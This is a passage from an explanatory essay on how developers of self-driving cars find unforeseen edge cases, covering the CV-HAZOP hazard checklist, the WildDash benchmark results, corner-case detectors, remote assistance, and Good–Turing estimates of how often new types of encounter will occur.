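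The researchers also outlined the hazards in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Boxes of similar size in random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI figures are less reliable because laser measurements of the true distance covered only 37% of the outlined pixels. The experts who chose which areas to outline also probably knew where stereo vision struggles. The experiment shows that the entries describe real difficulties, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

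A guide word has to be applied to a parameter. CV-HAZOP identifies hazards that destroy information between the scene and the output of a vision algorithm, but Waymo's cars may have recorded the Phoenix pickup without any such loss. If an analyst added the parameter "direction of travel compared with the direction a vehicle faces", applying the guide word "other than" would identify the case of a truck rolling backwards, but that parameter is an obvious choice only after the collision.

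To evaluate a taxonomy fairly, without hindsight, a team could complete its list and leave it unchanged for a year while collecting reports of new incidents. People who had not worked on the list would then count how many incidents matched an entry specific enough to have led to a test. An entry such as "unexpected movement of a vehicle" shouldn't count, because it would match almost anything.

Zendel and colleagues did not consider their list final and planned to update it with lessons from tests and from systems already in use. By 2018, according to *WildDash*, it had more than 1,000 entries.

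### From a thousand hazards to ten clusters

*WildDash* turned the list into a dataset for semantic segmentation. It kept the relevant entries, removed most hazards that involve time because the task used single images, and grouped the rest into ten clusters: blur, road coverage, lens distortion, the car's own bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air, dirt or reflections on the windscreen, and unusual versions of known objects. Real recordings didn't provide enough images to test each hazard separately, and it was often impossible to tell which hazard had caused an effect such as blur.

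They chose about 1,800 frames from dashcam videos on YouTube and reduced them to 70 public validation images and 141 benchmark images with secret labels. Each image has a severity of none, low or high for every cluster. The impact of a cluster compares the network's mIoU at these severities:

impact = 1 − (lower of the scores at low and high severity) / (higher of the scores at no and low severity)

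An impact of 0.5 means that the hazard halves the score. The table gives results for a network trained on 18,000 images from Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset with worldwide coverage, with mIoU in per cent:

| Cluster | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
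| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

A network trained on Cityscapes scored 63.8% on Cityscapes but only 15.4% on the WildDash benchmark. Different countries and cameras probably explain part of this drop, but the score on the ordinary benchmark had clearly overstated the network's ability.

The result for particles supports the objection. The cluster combines fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and its impact of 0.03 would suggest that none of them matters much. The researchers noticed that results within the cluster varied widely and planned to split it. Until they do, a team could cover the category using only examples of light snow, which would tell them nothing about fog.

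The benchmark also contains 15 negative test cases, which are images outside the task that a network should mark as invalid. They include an aquarium, an anthill, a white wall and a street scene turned upside down. In the upside-down scene, the network confused road and sky at the top of the image, presumably because it had learned where each usually appears. Its confidence was significantly lower on altered and out-of-scope images, so a system might use low confidence to reject them. People had to think of these 15 images too, but the images test whether a network can detect invalid input in general, not whether it can handle aquariums or anthills in particular.

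The Phoenix case would probably have been lost when the researchers turned the checklist into a dataset. It involves motion, which they mostly removed, and their labelling rules give a trailer the same label as the vehicle towing it. In 2022, Zendel introduced separate labels for pickups and vans, which would distinguish a pickup from a car but not a towed pickup from one driving normally.

### Recognising surprises without a list

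Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases relative to the training data, which they say requires no manual specification. Applying the definition still requires a trained model and a threshold. Developers could choose a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, but that controls only the false alarms. They can't use the training data to determine what share of unknown cases the detector will miss.

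The evidence for such detectors also comes from cases that people had imagined, such as fog and foreign streets. Any test of unknown cases has this limitation, since somebody has to choose the test images. At best, researchers can keep those images from the people who build the detector.

Schmidt and colleagues' framework probably would not have flagged the towed pickup. A truck at an odd angle would hardly change the averaged image features, and a pickup is a familiar object. The surprising thing was its motion, which a single image doesn't show.

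Even a perfect detector can flag an unforeseen case only once it is in front of the car. Koopman still considers such detection essential because he expects companies will never catch every edge case in advance. Robotaxi companies already rely on remote assistants, people who advise a car when it requests help. Koopman argues that this is safe only if the car detects when it needs help and the assistant understands the situation, has enough time and control to resolve it, and avoids serious mistakes.

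Overconfidence makes it difficult for a model to detect when it needs help. If Waymo's software assigned high confidence to its wrong prediction about the pickup, that prediction would not have triggered a request for help. Time would also have been short. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds.

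### Estimating how many encounters will be new

Developers can't list the cases they have missed, but they can estimate how often they will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, uses the types that appear only once in a log:

share of new types among the next encounters ≈ encounters of types seen only once / all encounters

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 1,200 of them are of types that appear only once. The estimate is then 1,200/10,000, so about 12 of the next 100 encounters will be of types that aren't in the log. Each of those 1,200 encounters would have been of a new type if it had come last, because no other encounter in the log is of the same type. If the order of encounters is random, the last one logged had a 1,200 in 10,000 chance of being of a new type, and the next one should have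 about the same chance.

The estimate would still be 12% if all the company's categories were full, with the 10,000 encounters spread evenly over the nine subtypes at about 1,100 each. This supports the objection's conclusion, but the estimate can also provide evidence that full categories cannot. If almost every type in a log appears many times, there is reason to believe that few new types remain, at least for the same kind of driving.

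The estimate can also distinguish Koopman's two cases. After a billion miles, the car with 100 kinds of surprise would have met nearly all of them several times, so its estimate would be close to 0%, compared with about 99% for the car with 100,000 kinds. After 100 million miles, the estimates would already differ, at about 37% for the first car and almost 100% for the second.

These figures hold only under several assumptions:

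- Future driving resembles the driving in the log. A company that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city should expect more new types. So should one whose cars record only what their software recognises, since the log would leave out many surprises.
- Encounters are independent. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, so a log that counted them separately would show this type twice and leave it out of the types seen once. The company should count such collisions as one event.
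- Types have a sensible size. If the company treats the five levels as its types, each will appear many times and the estimate will be 0%. If it treats every encounter as a separate type, the estimate will be 100%. A reasonable rule is to put two encounters in the same type if the same fix would probably deal with both.

The company therefore still needs a taxonomy, and one more detailed than five levels. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, because the 12% could all be odd but harmless vehicles. The company could count only near-collisions, but it would then have much less data. If 30 of 40 near-collisions were of types seen only once, the estimate would be 75%, and chance alone could easily shift it by ten percentage points.
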